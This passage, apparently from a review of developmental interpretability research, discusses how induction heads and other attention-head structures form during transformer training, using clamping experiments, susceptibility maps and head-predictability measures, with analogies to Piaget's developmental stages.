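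Testing every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. In the network with three weights, a researcher could track a by setting b and c to 1 at each checkpoint and measuring the loss. But a has reached only 0.02 by time 50, halfway through the wait, so it would appear to develop suddenly near time 99. If b and c are instead held at 1 throughout training, a gets halfway by time 0.7. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in the transformer. Copying still seemed to arrive suddenly when they supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, but it developed smoothly when they supplied perfect matching throughout training.

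The checkpoint test is still useful for finding when a change happened, but it cannot show whether a component changed late because it learns slowly or because something else had to change first.

### Later training experiments

Clamping has since helped explain how a model can lose an ability it has learned. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave each character a permanent label, so that a similar two-layer model could either read the label from the sequence or memorize it. The model first learned to read the label from the sequence, as in the earlier task. Later it switched to a mixed strategy in which it output the memorized label only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

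The switch changed the whole model's behavior, but it happened almost entirely in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. To check this, the researchers combined parts of different checkpoints. Using the second layer and unembedding from the final checkpoint with the first layer from any checkpoint after the initial drop barely affected behavior. When they kept the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the model behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint. A change in one layer can therefore look like a reorganization of the whole network.

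The first layer nevertheless relied on the second. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only the first strategy could work, a new model stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly if the researchers froze its second layer and unembedding at their final weights from the earlier run. The model in that run had once used the first strategy, which might have shaped those weights, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a model trained only on data for the mixed strategy. These weights helped only if they came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

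Dependence can therefore change during training. A second layer that is developing for one purpose can make another strategy possible for a time, then become too specialized to support it. A single clamp from the end of training might not reveal this. The result calls for some caution because these clamps fixed weights, while the main 2024 experiments fixed activations. The 2024 experiments showed that a finished first layer helps much more if it comes from a run with the same starting weights, probably because the other layer can then use its output more easily. A similar mismatch between layers could explain some of the failures in the 2025 experiments.

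Other researchers have changed the training data instead of the network. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a circuit that retrieves labels from earlier in a text, and a gate that controls when it does so. The paper reports that in small transformers trained from scratch, the gate formed when the training data sometimes penalized retrieval, but not when retrieval was always right. This is causal evidence about what makes a component develop, but the cause it identifies is the data, not another component.

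*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) changes the training data of much larger models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to discourage copying and study how more abstract in-context learning develops in relation to the induction circuit. It also cites an experiment on a 3-million-parameter language model, in which giving some tokens more or less weight in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

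Changing the data is easier than clamping in a large model, since nobody has to identify the relevant heads in advance. But it is less precise, because if a change in the text delays induction heads and something else also develops late, the second delay could come from the missing heads or directly from the altered text. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also notes that few related studies change only the data in a full training run on natural language. They often use artificial tasks or change the training objective or the architecture.

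### Testing dependence in a large model

A convincing test on a large language model would need several copies of the same training run:

1. Start from a checkpoint saved before the change, with the same optimizer state and the same order of training text.
2. Continue one copy normally. In a second copy, hold back the component of interest, along with any others that could replace it.
3. In a third copy, hold back an unrelated set of components of similar size, because any restriction may slow learning.
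4. Compare when the remaining components change, using a measure such as attention patterns as well as the loss.
5. Reverse the test by holding back the components that seemed to depend on the first one, and repeat everything with other starting weights.

Finding the right checkpoint can be difficult. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the earliest public OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch induction heads forming. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, they found that the onset depends on the number of texts per training step, B, and the length of each text in tokens, C, but not noticeably on the size of the model:

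training steps before onset ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The formula gives about step 390 for Pythia, which was trained on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. For the two-layer attention-only model, trained on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, it gives about step 1,400, but the induction heads' attention pattern did not appear until after step 8,500. The formula may not hold for other designs and training settings.

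The compute needed for a clamped run depends mainly on how long the change takes. Singh and colleagues estimate that each step of a clamped run takes about three times as much compute as the corresponding test on a saved checkpoint, because the network has to learn as well as make predictions. The total can still be lower if the clamped network learns quickly. Pythia 1B had at least one induction head by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through its training, so researchers could repeat that early period many times with less compute than one full run. Testing the spread of attention sinks in OLMo 1B would take far more, since each copy would have to train on about 147 billion tokens just to cover the gap between the two checkpoints.

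Choosing what to clamp is harder in a large model. Singh and colleagues knew what a perfect induction head should do in their task and had only eight candidate heads in the second layer. Larger models have many more heads that could take over, and some of the first induction heads in 1-billion-parameter models later changed roles. A clamp on a fixed set of heads might therefore stop targeting the right components as training continues.

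## Looking for one organization across components

A previous-token head and an induction head can belong to one mechanism even if they form thousands of steps apart. If a stage has a unified structure, it may lie in how the components are organized rather than in when they change. Tests so far have mostly examined one head, or one link between heads, at a time. Researchers looking for an organization across a whole network need a measure that covers all its components at once.

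### How each head responds to a change in the text

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes such a measure from physics. Physicists can study a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much its magnetization changes. They call the rate of change the material's *susceptibility*. The paper applies the same method to a network, with a slight change in the training text as the field and a component's response as the magnetization.

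The response builds on the refined LLC, which comes from averaging the rise in loss, φ, over random settings of one component's weights. Now replace a small share h of the training text with other text. Some settings become slightly better than before and others slightly worse, so the average of φ shifts. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this shift:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The angle brackets stand for the average, which gives more weight to settings with a low loss L, as in the LLC estimator. Differentiating with respect to h turns the definition into a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together:

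χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the added text minus the loss on the original text. Researchers can therefore compute the response from samples on the original text, without retraining the network. If the added text is a single token y after a context x, with a loss of ℓ, the formula becomes

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose three random settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ℓ − L is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 at those settings. The covariance is 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Disturbing the head worsens the prediction of this token more than average, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token less likely, which they call *suppression*.

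Repeating the calculation for every head gives each token in context a vector with one entry per head, or 16 entries in the two-layer language model. Baker and colleagues drew the samples with SGLD, using four chains of 100 draws for each head. The cost rises quickly with model size. One checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, cost about $5,000, so repeating the calculation at many checkpoints of a large model would be expensive.

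The estimator has a feature that matters for any claim about unity. It does not take both parts of the covariance from the same samples:

estimate = −⟨φ × (ℓ − L)⟩ + ⟨φ⟩ × ⟨ℓ − L⟩′

The plain brackets average over settings in which only the head's weights vary. The bracket with a prime averages over settings in which all the network's weights vary, so for a given token it is the same number for every head. This shared number could make the heads look more alike than they are. A simple check would be to recompute the vectors with each head's own samples in both terms and see how much of the similarity remains.

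### Mapping the tokens at four checkpoints

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used these vectors to follow the two-layer model through training. They computed a vector at four checkpoints for each of 260,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 collections of text, and rescaled each head's values to the same average and spread. They then plotted each token as a point using UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions so that those with similar vectors stay close together.

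| Step | Stage just ending | Arrangement of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | A long, thin body with little separation between kinds of token |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Some spacing tokens (spaces, newlines and tabs) have split off; induction tokens are still mixed with the rest |
| 17,500 | LM4 | The body is thicker, with induction tokens along one side and word endings along the other; the spacing tokens have rejoined it at one end |
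| 49,900 | LM5 | The spacing tokens form a fin that joins the body at both ends |

An induction token here is one that completes a repeat of an uncommon pair, such as the second "sat" in "cat sat ... cat sat". Along its length, the body goes from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress.

Wang, Baker and colleagues measured the shape using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the next, and so on. By the end of training, the first direction accounted for 95.2% of the variation, the second for 2.6% and the third for 0.6%. All the heads contribute to the first direction in much the same way. If they contributed exactly equally, 95.2% would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.95 between pairs of heads, far above most of the correlations between children's abilities.

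This is weaker evidence for one organization than it looks, because the first direction was even more dominant at step 900, when it accounted for 98.8% of the variation. At that point, the model had learned little beyond which token tends to follow which. The common pattern was already present, so no later stage can have introduced it. Later training added differentiation, as the share of variation outside the first direction rose from 1.2% to 4.8%.

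The induction tokens separated during LM4. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variation among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The heads' average response to induction tokens had been rising slowly since about step 2,000 and sped up sometime before step 10,000, although the change looks like a single event in the maps alone.

Other parts of the map changed at other times. The response to spacing tokens began to change around step 1,000. The fin reached its final shape only in LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant change. Within the fin, tokens preceded by more spaces lie further out, so the model seems to have learned to count spaces. If the map shows one organization, its parts developed thousands of steps apart, as in horizontal décalage, and at least one part developed across several stages.

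Wang, Baker and colleagues found much the same arrangement in three more runs with different starting weights and a different order of training text. The same kinds of token ended up in the same regions, and every run developed a spacing fin, although different heads performed induction. The runs varied more in how they reached this arrangement, with spacing tokens splitting off from the body in only two of the four. The researchers examined the additional runs less closely and do not know why they differed.

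### What the map can distort

A flat picture cannot preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. UMAP mostly preserves which points are neighbors, so the distance between two far-apart regions means little. UMAP also tends to spread points evenly, including where the original vectors are tightly packed. With too few neighbors, it can break a continuous cloud into false clusters. Wang, Baker and colleagues therefore redrew the maps with neighbor counts from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and kept only the features that appeared every time.

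A feature can pass this check and still look more important than it is. The spacing fin is one of the most striking parts of the map, but it disappears in a plot of the first three principal directions. The information that separates it seems to lie in the remaining directions, which together hold only 1.6% of the variation. So the size of a shape on the map is a poor guide to how much of the network's response it represents. The percentages are safer evidence that the induction tokens are separate, since they come from the vectors themselves.

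### Why a common pattern may not be a common system

Sixteen heads could respond to text in 16 unrelated ways. Nearly all the variation in their responses lies along one or two directions, so the responses are similar. But heads that never exchanged information could also respond similarly because they learned from the same text, just as the children's shoe sizes tracked their classification skills because both increased with age.

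Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, give a theoretical reason to take this possibility seriously. They break the text into patterns and show that a token's vector is a sum over those patterns:

vector = sum of (strength of the pattern in the token × network's response to the pattern) − constant

The strengths depend only on the text, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar vectors in any network that responds to those patterns. Gordon and colleagues first removed the pattern common to all tokens, which would have hidden the differences between them. In Pythia-14M, they then found 510 clusters of tokens with similar vectors, from prepositions to closing HTML tags, and the clusters remained when they recomputed the vectors in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The similar maps from the four runs of the two-layer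 model may likewise reflect the text those runs shared.

The second direction is more informative about the network itself. When Baker and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, this direction separated the induction circuit's heads and the current-token head from the other heads in all four runs. The method recovered a known group of cooperating heads without using their attention patterns. But the direction accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. When Wang, Baker and colleagues analyzed both layers together, the second direction mainly separated the two layers, although the induction heads were still the second-layer heads closest to the first-layer side.

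In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this direction by changing the training. They scored tokens by their position along it, then trained new models in which the tokens at the induction end counted zero, one, two or four times as much toward the loss as usual, with four models for each weighting. With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With a weight of four, the heads formed sooner and more strongly, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

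This is a fairer test of an organization than fitting one afterwards, because Wang and Murfet used the direction to predict what would happen in new training runs. But like other experiments that change the training data, it cannot show whether the heads depend on one another. The result also suggests that any integration is limited, since much of the network seems to have developed without the induction circuit that LM4 is named after. With induction nearly absent, the heads' responses to most other kinds of token stayed broadly the same, though their responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat.

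### Heads that can predict one another

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention heads have in common by testing whether a linear formula can predict one head's query, key or value for a token from another head's. The score, R², is the share of the variation that the formula explains.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the average R² for keys was below 0.05 before training, about what chance would give. Each key has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so with random weights and evenly spread inputs, one head's key would explain about 3% of the variation in another's. After training, the median R² was at least 0.5, and five well-chosen heads together explained an average of 76% of the variation in another head's keys.

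A high R² need not mean that the heads' weights have become similar. If training concentrates most of the variation in the residual stream along a few directions, any two heads that read those directions will predict each other well. The study therefore also compared the weights, using the *overlap dimension* of each layer:

overlap = sum of the heads' separate ranks − rank of all their matrices side by side

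The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads. If two heads each read three directions but together read only five independent ones, they share one. In practice, the rank depends on how weak a direction must be to be treated as zero.

The researchers tracked the overlap as OLMo-2 7B trained. After 100 steps, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five directions. The overlap then grew steadily, fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, while the values stayed nearly separate. Heads also became easier to predict from others in the same layer. At the start, almost every head's best predictor was in another layer, but by 50,000 to 100,000 steps, most heads had their best predictor in their own layer. The early result means little, because every prediction was poor then and the other layers offered many more candidates.

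Steady growth does not fit a stage well because it has no natural boundary. Brainerd counted smooth growth in children's abilities against Piaget's stages for the same reason. A boundary would need a burst, or a point at which the accumulated overlap suddenly made something else possible. There could still have been bursts that the published curve doesn't show, because it averages over all the layers, and sharp changes in different layers at different times could add up to a smooth rise. Several of the checkpoints are also about ten times as many tokens into training as the one before, so a burst could have happened between them.

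### Integration or redundancy

Similar heads may simply be doing the same work. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* tested how far one head could replace another by storing the keys and values of only half the heads and reconstructing the rest from them. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. On mathematics tests with Llama, reconstructing only the keys lowered scores by 2 points, and reconstructing only the values lowered them by 4.3.

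The heads are therefore partly redundant, more in their keys (how other tokens find them) than in what they copy. Redundancy makes integration harder to detect and can be a sign that there is none, as with the interchangeable second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' character task. An induction circuit, by contrast, doesn't require its two heads to have similar keys.

The growing overlap also doesn't show that one head's change caused another's. The study leaves the cause open but suggests that the heads in a layer may align because they all learn from the same input. If so, each head might have moved in the same direction without the others. Researchers could test this by freezing half the heads in a layer early in training and measuring whether the other half still come to overlap as much with one another.

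Of these measures, susceptibilities come closest to Piaget's structure d'ensemble, because they describe how all the heads respond to many kinds of text, regardless of when each head formed. Overlap measures only how similar the heads are, whereas Piaget's structure was a system of operations that fit together. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a stage is unified, because heads that learn separately from the same text could also end up responding alike or sharing directions.
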